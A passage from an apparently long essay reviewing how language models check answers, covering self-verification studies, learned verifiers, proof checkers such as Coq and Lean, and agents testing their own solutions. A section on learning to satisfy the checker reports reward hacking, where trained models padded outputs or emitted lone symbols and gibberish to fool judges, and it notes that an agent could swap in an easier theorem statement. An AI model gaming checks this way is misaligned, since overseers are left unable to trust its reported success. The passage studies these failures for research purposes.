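2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If the candidate is "fluid around the left lung" and the rival is "fluid around the right lung", the question might be which side shows a hidden lower corner of the lung.
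3. Another copy sees only the image and this question, and writes down what it observes.
4. A further copy sees that record and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the record supports. The candidate stands only if it is the one supported.

The third step matters most to the logic because the copy that looks at the image has no information about which answer its observation will favor. It also answers a narrower question than the original, so the misreading that produced the candidate is less likely to determine the result. Like turning over the 7 in the card puzzle, the check tests for an observation that would prove the answer wrong.

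The improvement has a cost, which becomes clear when we work out both kinds of rejection from the averages that Jin and colleagues report.

| | Plain check | Check that could refute the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 27% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 16% | 38% |
| Accuracy after five rounds of checking and revision, from 41.2% at the start | 38.6% | 41.3% |

The more specific check caught over twice as many wrong answers, but also rejected over twice as many right ones. Over five rounds, it prevented the loss of accuracy that the plain check caused, but did not improve the answers. It would be more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. If these averages applied to a model that is right 41% of the time, 45% of the answers that passed the plain check would be right, compared with 52% of those that passed the specific one.

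We shouldn't assume the 71% applies to today's best models. The six models are small, and medical images are unusually hard for them. On general images, five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often. The models' greater leniency towards their own errors is more likely to hold elsewhere, because studies of text have found something similar.

### Repeating a fault and checking only part of a task

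A model can also fail to fix a mistake that someone else has found for it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and could not copy a known test item. Only 59 of the 256 first attempts met these rules. The models then explained why each rejected question had failed, wrote themselves advice, and tried again.

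When a retry failed, it had the same type of fault as the first attempt 85.36% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 74.69%, because a few types of fault accounted for most failures. When the models had to invent questions, about 13% of retries succeeded, compared with 17% of first attempts. When they had to find and adapt existing trick questions, 44% of retries succeeded, compared with 29% of first attempts. A plain request to try again worked about as well as most forms of reflection, and reasoning models had no advantage. Other language models did most of the grading, and they agreed only moderately with human graders.

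OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in number every day, and incorrectly wrote that the puzzle was not part of the published tests. On the retry, the model proposed the same puzzle with the same justification. It probably had the information it needed to catch the mistake, since models can list the published items when asked, according to Weatherhead and colleagues.

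A model can also miss mistakes when it checks against evidence, because many answers make several claims at once and a checker may test only the most prominent. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built false claims to expose this failure in *When Verification Fails*. Suppose a trial report shows that a drug reduced headaches overall but not in patients over 65. The claim that it reduced headaches in all age groups is false, but the report clearly supports its main point, that the drug reduced headaches.

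The table shows how often three models rejected false claims when the error was in the prominent part and when it was in a less prominent part. The last column shows how often they accepted true claims.

| Model and material | Prominent error rejected | Less prominent error rejected | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, clinical trials | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, charts | 93% | 88% | 56% |
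| Claude Sonnet 4.5, clinical trials | 92% | 86% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, charts | 95% | 83% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, clinical trials | 87% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, charts | 87% | 61% | 76% |

Gemini missed far more of the less prominent errors, but it also accepted more of the true claims. When the researchers told it to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, it rejected more true claims and more false ones, and its results moved closer to Claude's. Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that the two models differ mainly in how strict they are, not in how well they tell true claims from false ones.

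To find the source of the difficulty, they also gave the models the relevant facts as a list, which brought no consistent improvement. Explaining how the facts fit together did help, so the models had apparently found the facts but not combined them. A reminder to check carefully can't do much for such errors, because the models are missing a step of reasoning rather than effort.

The claims above came from other people, but a small additional test suggests that the problem extends to a model's own answers. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, checked its own solutions to 200 hard science questions and 200 competition problems. Only about a quarter of its rejections were based on the actual error. Stricter instructions raised that share to 27–29%.

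### How different the checker has to be

The fourth condition for slow verification was that the check make different errors from the process that generated the answer. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the checker. Small open models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker examined one solution for each distinct answer without knowing how many votes each answer had. A fixed rule then either picked one of the answers or kept the majority answer. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with always taking the majority answer.

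| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the solutions | −3.3 points | −2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| A separate, stronger model | +5.0 points | +5.9 points | +3.5 points |

The prompt, the solutions and the rule were the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the checker. The stronger checker had helped select some of the problems, but it still gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on those it had not helped select. It did better when it reasoned freely than when it had to fill in a form that made it quote the problem and test each condition.

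Agrawal and colleagues also worked out how good a check has to be before it should overrule a vote. If an answer with v votes has odds ρ(v) of being right, a verdict should overturn the majority only when

P(verdict | answer right) / P(verdict | answer wrong) > ρ(majority's votes) / ρ(rival's votes)

Suppose answers with three votes out of four are right 80% of the time (odds of 4) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). To raise the minority answer's odds above the majority's, a favorable verdict on it must be more than 16 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. The plain check in Jin and colleagues' study passed 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, a ratio of less than 1.2. The tasks are different, but a check that weak could almost never justify overruling a three-to-one majority.

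Because the successful checker was both different and stronger, this experiment can't show how much each property contributed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives some evidence that difference matters. Models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions that they or models from the same family had written, and the more a checker's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a checker in another family.

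However, it isn't enough for a checker to have different training from the model it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, including their own. All three most easily spotted errors by Claude, the weakest of the three. Claude therefore caught its own errors more easily than those of the two stronger models, even though its training had more in common with its own solutions.

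Further training can improve a model's ability to check its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models checked their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. This matters most for the strongest models, because their developers have no stronger model to use as a checker. Those developers need a checker that differs from the generator in its training, the question it answers, or the evidence available to it.

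## Training a model to check

One way to make a checker differ from the generator is to train it to judge answers instead of writing them. Early checkers of this kind scored answers without explanation. Some recent ones write an analysis before scoring, and some share their weights with the generator.

### Choosing among many answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, created the GSM8K problems and trained an early checker on them in three steps:

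1. They briefly trained a GPT-3 model on worked solutions. This was the generator.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. They trained a second GPT-3 model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.

For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score from the checker. This method, called best-of-N, chooses among answers without changing them. It works because a model that is right only 20% of the time will produce at least one right answer in ten independent attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A perfect checker would therefore give a right answer 89% of the time, while choosing at random would give one 20% of the time. With the checker, a 6-billion-weight generator did slightly better than a 175-billion-weight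 model that answered directly.

Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the checker scored highly. Because the highest-scoring solution is chosen, one such solution can displace a correct one, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. If one solution in 500 is wrong but gets a near-perfect score, the chance of at least one appearing is 18% among 100 solutions and 86% among 1,000.

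Labels based on final answers also mark a solution correct when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and they don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They used these labels to train a checker that estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with 0.98 for every step scores 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25.

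When each method chose from 100 answers per question on recent exams, the step-level checker picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a whole-answer checker and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two checkers were trained on different data, but the step-level checker also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions.

Human labels on this scale are expensive, so researchers have since looked for substitutes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker that reasons about a solution and is rewarded only for correctly judging its outcome. This training also improves the checker's judgments of individual steps. Other researchers use formal verification tools to train step-level checkers, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

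Lightman and colleagues' checker scored all the steps in a single forward pass. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that step scorers generalize poorly to harder mathematics and typically do worse than models that write out a critique.

### A verifier for every token

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2*, took their design from dual-process theory. They called the generator System 1 and the verifier System 2, and had the verifier intervene while the generator was still writing. At each point, the generator proposes its most probable next tokens. If z(v) is the generator's raw score for token v and s(v) is the verifier's, the system chooses using

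z*(v) = z(v) + β·s(v)

where β sets how much influence the verifier has. Suppose the generator considers "8" twice as likely as "6", but the verifier scores "6" one point higher. With β = 1, "6" becomes e/2, or about 1.4, times as likely as "8".

Yang and colleagues trained the verifier on pairs of tokens, one from a correct solution and one that had usually led the generator to a wrong answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 50.3% to 57.8% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and from 85.8% to 88.0% for the largest. Answers took about 1.2 times as long to generate.

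LLM2 nevertheless fails the first condition for slow verification, because its verifier acts before the answer is complete and never rechecks it afterward. It raises p in the earlier formula, the accuracy of first answers. Each of its judgments is also a quick score with no written reasoning, so the name "System 2" overstates how deliberate it is.

### Four stages with separate rewards

DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded whole outputs, including any useless checks in them. *Thinker* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) tries to fix this by dividing each problem into four stages and rewarding each separately.

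| Stage | Token limit | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | 1,000 | Answers concisely | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Verification | 6,000 | Says whether the fast answer is correct | 1 − p for accepting a right answer, p for rejecting a wrong one, otherwise 0 |
| Slow answer | 6,000 | Looks for the error and answers again | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Summary | 1,000 | Condenses the successful slow working | 1 if the answer stays the same, plus a small term that favors wording the model might have used in a fast answer |

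Here p is the recent accuracy of the fast answers. This weighting keeps the model from earning an easy reward by always giving the same verdict. If 80% of fast answers are right, a model that accepts everything earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, and one that rejects everything earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A perfect checker earns 0.32.

The summary stage is used only in training. It repeats the original question and rewards a short solution, so that the model may later answer quickly what it first worked out slowly. When Chung and colleagues left this stage out, one model's fast answers became about two percentage points less accurate, but its final answers were no less accurate.

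They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights and compared each with a copy trained in the ordinary way on the same questions. On a set of mostly mathematical tests, the weaker model's reported average accuracy was 27.3%, compared with 25.6% for its copy, and the stronger model's was 51.0%, compared with 45.9%. With its fast answers alone, the weaker model scored 25.2%, almost the same as its copy, which was allowed to write eight times as much.

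In an earlier version of the paper, the slower stages raised the stronger model's accuracy from 37.6% to 49.8%, but the weaker model's only from 26.8% to 27.9%. These gains combine the effect of the check with that of a second attempt under a much larger token limit, so they don't measure how good the check was. The transcripts give some reason to doubt it, because the models tended to fill the verification stage with repeated checks that reached the same verdict.

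The design also handles false rejections of correct answers poorly. In training, the program had the right answer and sent the model to the slow stage only when its fast answer was wrong, so the model was never trained to return to a right answer after wrongly rejecting it. In use, the model's own verdict determines whether the slow stage runs. After a rejection, the next prompt states that the first answer was incorrect, even if the verdict was mistaken.

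### A checker, a check on the checker and a prover

The Thinker method needs questions with known answers, which proofs don't have. A proof can also reach a true conclusion through a bad argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part system from the company DeepSeek that learned to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

The first is the checker. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The checker learned to write an analysis of a proof and then give a score s′. When the mathematicians' score was s, it earned

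1 − |s′ − s|

A checker can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while reporting faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score the checker's analyses too, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, the rise may partly reflect the first checker learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly, rather than more accurate ones.

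The third part is the prover, which starts from the checker's weights. It writes a proof followed by its own assessment of it, and earns

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is now the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table shows what the prover earns when that rating is 1.

| Checker's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
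|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't find a valid proof does better to report this than to present a flawed proof as correct, and it does best if it finds and fixes the flaws before it finishes. Without this training, the prover tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. This seems to be another case of the preference for one's own errors described in the previous section.

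As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and the checker needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The checker writes many independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the analysis counts only if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to a human expert.

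In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely. It works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so it too relies on the generation-verification gap.

For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs using analyses that had found faults. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

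Repeated checks work well when the checker misses faults at random. If each analysis has only a 10% chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the checker has never learned to recognize that kind of fault, all 64 will miss it.

### How well current models check proofs

Most people who want a proof checked will prompt a general model to do it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models. The models judged Olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and human experts had graded.

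The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, or (1 − f + d)/2 in the earlier notation. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. The models' average scores across the datasets and prompts ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting.

Even a checker with 87.7% accuracy can accept more flawed proofs than correct ones. If it is equally accurate on both kinds, and only 10 of 100 attempts at a hard problem are correct, it will accept about 9 correct proofs and 11 flawed ones. This is one reason to require more than one favorable verdict, as DeepSeek's search did.

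The smaller models' main weakness was leniency. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two larger models did, but the groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct ones. The smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Naik and colleagues describe two common failures. In one, the checker repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. In the other, it notices a gap, supplies the missing argument itself and accepts the proof as if the author had included it.

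Prompts had a large effect on every model. The worst was a strict prompt that demanded step-by-step evaluation, which lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at its high reasoning setting. This prompt made the models reject many correct proofs, perhaps because they flagged a step as unjustified when a later part of the proof resolved the problem.

Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would expose the errors the smaller models had missed. One prompt addresses the second failure by asking the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. Across twelve such prompts, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error at least once in nearly all of 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, it found the error in 108. The smaller models could evidently find many more errors than they normally did.

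Those prompts were too strict for everyday checking, so the researchers assembled a second set of twelve checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The same prompts also helped models that were not used in the search, which suggests that the models share many of their weaknesses.

### Pattern-matching applied twice

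A skeptic could object that a learned checker is also a neural network, so adding one just applies fast pattern-matching a second time. This is a fair description of some of the checkers above. Cobbe and colleagues found that a checker much smaller than the generator still worked well, and suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly.

Some general models are also easy to fool when they act as checkers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checkers that supply rewards for training. One of these studies tested responses that contained only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. A person testing answers against a rule would reject such responses.

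However, a pattern-matcher can still be a useful checker, like the experienced bookkeeper, if its mistakes differ from the generator's. A checker trained on thousands of labelled errors has information that a generator trained only on good solutions lacks. A checker that writes out an analysis can also do more than match patterns, by recalculating a step or looking for a counterexample. The objection therefore applies to a checker to the extent that it relies on superficial signs of a good answer or makes the same mistakes as the generator.

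### Learning to satisfy the checker

The more serious problem arises when the checker's verdict is used as the reward, because training then favors any answer the checker marks correct, including wrong ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model increases its reward this way while doing worse at the real task.

Normally nobody can measure this exactly, because developers who could compute the truth wouldn't need an imperfect checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the truth can be computed. A model had to cite the features of a request that determined whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each. The researchers trained a small model with various imperfect checkers and used this program to track its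 true score, which started at 0.731.

| Checker used in training | Final score according to that checker | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | Same as the true score | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Rewards citing enough features to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Rewards only the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second checker, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The model already stated the decision correctly, so the third checker gave it full marks almost from the start, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The padding did damage in all ten replication runs, though the damage varied in size and was clearly beyond chance in only seven.

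The second and third checkers were fixed programs, so this danger isn't specific to learned checkers. A language model used as a judge did no measurable harm in the same experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the worst damage came from checkers that gave too much credit for something the model could easily do more of.

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their review. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In theory, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

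J = d − f

the detection rate minus the false rejection rate. J is 0.5 for the selective checker in the earlier example and 0 for the indiscriminate one, which would teach the model nothing. In one study, a model still climbed from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when the experimenters reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when they reversed none.

A checker's errors are far more harmful when the model can learn to trigger them. When experimenters planted a flaw that made the checker accept wrong answers associated with the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another study, after a model was trained against a language-model judge, 94% of its outputs were "Thought Process:".

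Training a checker can even make this worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model that was trained as a checker and then judged a fixed set of answers accurately. When its judgments were used to reward a generator, the generator learned to write a lone bracket or long stretches of gibberish that the checker accepted, and training collapsed. Training didn't collapse when the reward came from the same small model without the extra training, or from a rule-based checker. High accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a checker will stay accurate against a generator that has learned to exploit it.

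One way to reduce the risk is to use a more accurate checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two checkers for medical and scientific answers and had a panel of other models score the results. With the weaker checker, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, but with the stronger one, the panel's score rose until the end of training.

Developers can also retrain the checker on the generator's latest output, as DeepSeek did. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved.

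Finally, they can bring in information from outside the two models. Thinker uses known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used expert scores in its early rounds. A little outside information may be enough in some settings. One study trained a model on its own majority answers and prevented collapse by adding correct labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems. In another, the experimenters planted a flaw in the checker. They had to substitute a perfect checker at every second step to prevent collapse, and the model still kept exploiting the flaw.

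The expert grades are the best evidence that DeepSeek's prover learned more than how to get high scores from its checker. If it had only learned to write proofs that passed the checker, mathematicians would have rejected many of them. The grades cover a small number of competition problems, though. Shao and colleagues also compared the prover with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems, but that evidence is much weaker because they graded the proofs with their own checker, and the prover had trained against that family of checkers.

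### Learned checkers and the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions to the checkers that judge complete answers.

| Condition | Scorers that choose among answers | Thinker | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that the checker can reject | Yes, but the system still returns the best of a bad set | Yes | Yes |
| Standard is a rule or evidence | Only indirectly, through the labels it learned from | Partly, since the model can recalculate | Mostly, since the checker has to name specific faults |
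| Starts when needed | Yes, it scores every answer | Yes, it checks every fast answer | Yes, it checks every proof |
| Errors differ from generation | Partly, through different training | Doubtful, with the same weights and the first attempt in view | Partly, through expert labels, but the final model both writes and checks |
| Verdict changes the output | Yes | Yes, including when the verdict is wrong | Yes |

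Learned checkers easily meet the third condition, which people and reasoning models often fail to meet. The fourth is harder to meet and to test. The final version of DeepSeekMath-V2 uses the same weights to write a proof and to check it 64 times, so if the weights encode a theorem incorrectly, the model may use the wrong version in the proof and accept it in all 64 checks. A mathematician could find the mistake by looking up the theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean could find it if somebody first translated the proof into Lean's formal language.

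## Checks by programs that follow fixed rules

A learned checker can make the same mistake as the model it checks. A rule-based checker avoids this by applying fixed, written rules. Proof checkers, test suites and constraint solvers work this way, as did the small program that Nye and colleagues used to reject impossible sentences in GPT-3's stories. This design is the closest to a separate System 2 that follows rules, because the model only proposes an answer and a program accepts or rejects it.

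### One loop with a proof checker

A proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The proof has to be in a formal language such as Lean or Coq (now called Rocq). *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the language model GLM-5.2 had to complete a Coq proof that the order of addition doesn't matter. Coq takes 0 + m = m as part of the definition of addition, but m + 0 = m needs a proof.

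1. The statement was that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers n and m.
2. GLM-5.2 proposed a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for 0 and that it carries over from each number to the next. At one point it had assumed m = m + 0 and needed to show the same for the next number, S(m) = S(m + 0), where S means "add one". It told Coq to replace m with m + 0.
3. Coq replaced m on both sides, which gave S(m + 0) = S(m + 0 + 0). The two sides still didn't match, so Coq rejected the proof, named the faulty line and printed the two expressions that it couldn't match.
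4. GLM-5.2 worked out that it had misused the assumption. In the revised proof it removed the S from both sides, which left exactly what it had assumed.
5. Coq accepted the new version and produced a compiled file.

The error message makes this very different from asking a model to look for problems in its own answer. It contained new information about what was wrong and where, and it appeared only because something really was wrong. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because if a model invents nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

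Coq checked only the proof, though. GLM-5.2 rewrote the whole file, including the theorem's statement. If it had substituted an easier statement, Coq would have accepted a valid proof of the easier one.

### A solver that can take words back

A language model can't delete a token once it has written it. Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation*, get around this by putting a constraint solver in charge of the writing. A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules. Here the values are words, and in a simple example the rule is that the text must not contain the letter "e":

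1. The language model proposes likely next words.
2. The solver removes every word with an "e" in it.
3. It adds one of the remaining words to the text and asks for the next proposals.
4. If no proposal survives, it goes back, removes an earlier word and tries another.

Some rules are harder to enforce one word at a time. Suppose a sentence needs exactly two more words, totaling ten characters. If the solver chooses a seven-letter word, only a three-letter word can follow, but the language model hasn't yet proposed any words for the last position. Bonlarron and colleagues added a second model, BERT, which can fill in blanks ahead of the current word. The solver uses BERT's guesses to avoid words that would probably make it impossible to finish the sentence within the rules.

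They tested this on sentences of exactly 82 characters. The original solver called the language model 444 times, backtracked 375 times and found three sentences. The version with BERT and better handling of word fragments called the language model 359 times and BERT 32 times, backtracked 170 times and found ten sentences.

The language model was small and old, and a current model might manage some of these tasks without the solver. But the solver ensures that every finished sentence has the right length, however weak the model is, though it doesn't ensure that the sentence is good. The solver also rejects text while the sentence is still being written, so like LLM2 it improves the first answer rather than testing a complete one.

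### A fast solver, a slow solver and a controller

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a design that follows dual-process theory more closely. The design, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), has fast solvers, slow solvers and a controller. Fast solvers answer from past experience and start automatically whenever a problem arrives. Slow solvers usually reason with explicit rules and run only when the controller calls them.

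The controller decides in two phases. It first checks the fast answer and the fast solver's confidence and past record. If the answer is good enough, or there is no time for a slow solver, the controller accepts it. If the answer falls short and the task requires a fully correct one, the controller calls a slow solver. If a partly correct answer would do, the controller enters a second phase and calls the slow solver only if the expected improvement is worth the extra time. Between problems, it can re-solve old ones with the slow solver alone and use the comparison to adjust how often it calls that solver.

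In one experiment, SOFAI had to find routes across grids with hidden obstacles and penalties. It used both solvers at first but relied mainly on the fast one after about 150 routes. Its penalties averaged 156, compared with 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast solver alone. The article says that SOFAI did better on every criterion, but in its results the slow solver found shorter routes and the fast solver took less time.

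The second experiment included a real check. The task was to plan a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks into a given arrangement. The fast solver was Plansformer, a small language model trained on planning problems. A program simulated each plan and counted how many goals it achieved. If the plan missed any and there was enough time, the controller called a conventional planning program. The table gives averages over six kinds of problem, with 100 problems each.

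| Planner | Time | Correct plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 2.2 s | 71% | 68% |
| FastDownward, a planner that looks for the shortest plan | 17.1 s | 76% | 76% |
| SOFAI with FastDownward | 8.7 s | 84% | 81% |
| LPG, a quicker planner | 0.7 s | 100% | 46% |
| SOFAI with LPG | 2.4 s | 100% | 76% |

LPG found a correct plan for every problem without a language model, in less than a third of the time that SOFAI took. Using the language model made the plans shorter. In this system, the simulation does the checking, and the slow solver produces a new answer without examining the old one. On the grids, where SOFAI had no checking program, the controller judged a fast answer by confidence and past results, which is closer to a feeling of rightness than to a test.

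### Fermat's Last Theorem

By late 2026, language models and proof checkers together could handle some of the longest arguments in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It has a long history of convincing but faulty proofs. People submitted 621 incorrect proofs in the first year after a prize was announced in 1908. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him about a year to fix.

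In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's known argument, so their achievement was checking the proof rather than discovering it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

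The agents divided the work into 29,511 smaller theorems. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. But on the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false statement because it had reasoned through one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed the mistake, it could only have wasted time, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement.

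When the last piece was in place, the agents' shared platform marked the theorem "Proved". But the platform had checked each piece separately, assuming the statements that it relied on. That alone doesn't rule out, for example, two theorems that each depend on the other. The team therefore did more checks:

- They recompiled all the pieces outside the platform and then built them as a single project. The build would fail if the proof contained a placeholder or used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
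- A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and it ran the whole proof through Lean's core again.
- A second program, which applies the same logical rules but has different code, accepted every part.

The check on axioms can catch invalid proofs that Lean marks as correct. Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem marked as correct (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug was outside Lean's core, and a list of the proof's axioms showed an extra one.

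Proof checkers also help with new results. In September 2026 OpenAI resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

### Security properties of 123 libraries

Software developers often test a library (code that other programs reuse) by fuzzing, which means feeding it many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input.

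Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read the proofs if a program checks them.

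The proofs cover a precise and fairly narrow claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash or memory error. They could still produce the wrong output, so an image-decoding library that turned every picture upside down could have the same proof.

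### Ten agents that choose their own tests

Most work that people give to language models comes without a formal statement to prove. An agent setting up a server or repairing a program can still run commands and check the results, but it has to decide which commands would reveal a mistake.

Luo and colleagues measured how well ten agents check their own solutions on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each agent attempted every task three times. Three language models read the record of each attempt and identified when the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and what its checks found. To determine whether the solution was right before the agent checked it, the researchers repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

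| | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its complete solution | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Alarms that were right | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |

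The agents checked their work without being told to, so unlike people, they don't need a feeling of doubt to start. However, the first figure is on the high side because even confirming that a file existed counted as a check.

The low reliability of a pass may seem odd, given that the checks passed 90% of right solutions and caught 61% of wrong ones. The reason is that only 31.93% of the first solutions were right. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passed solution is right, using p for the accuracy of first solutions, d for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate:

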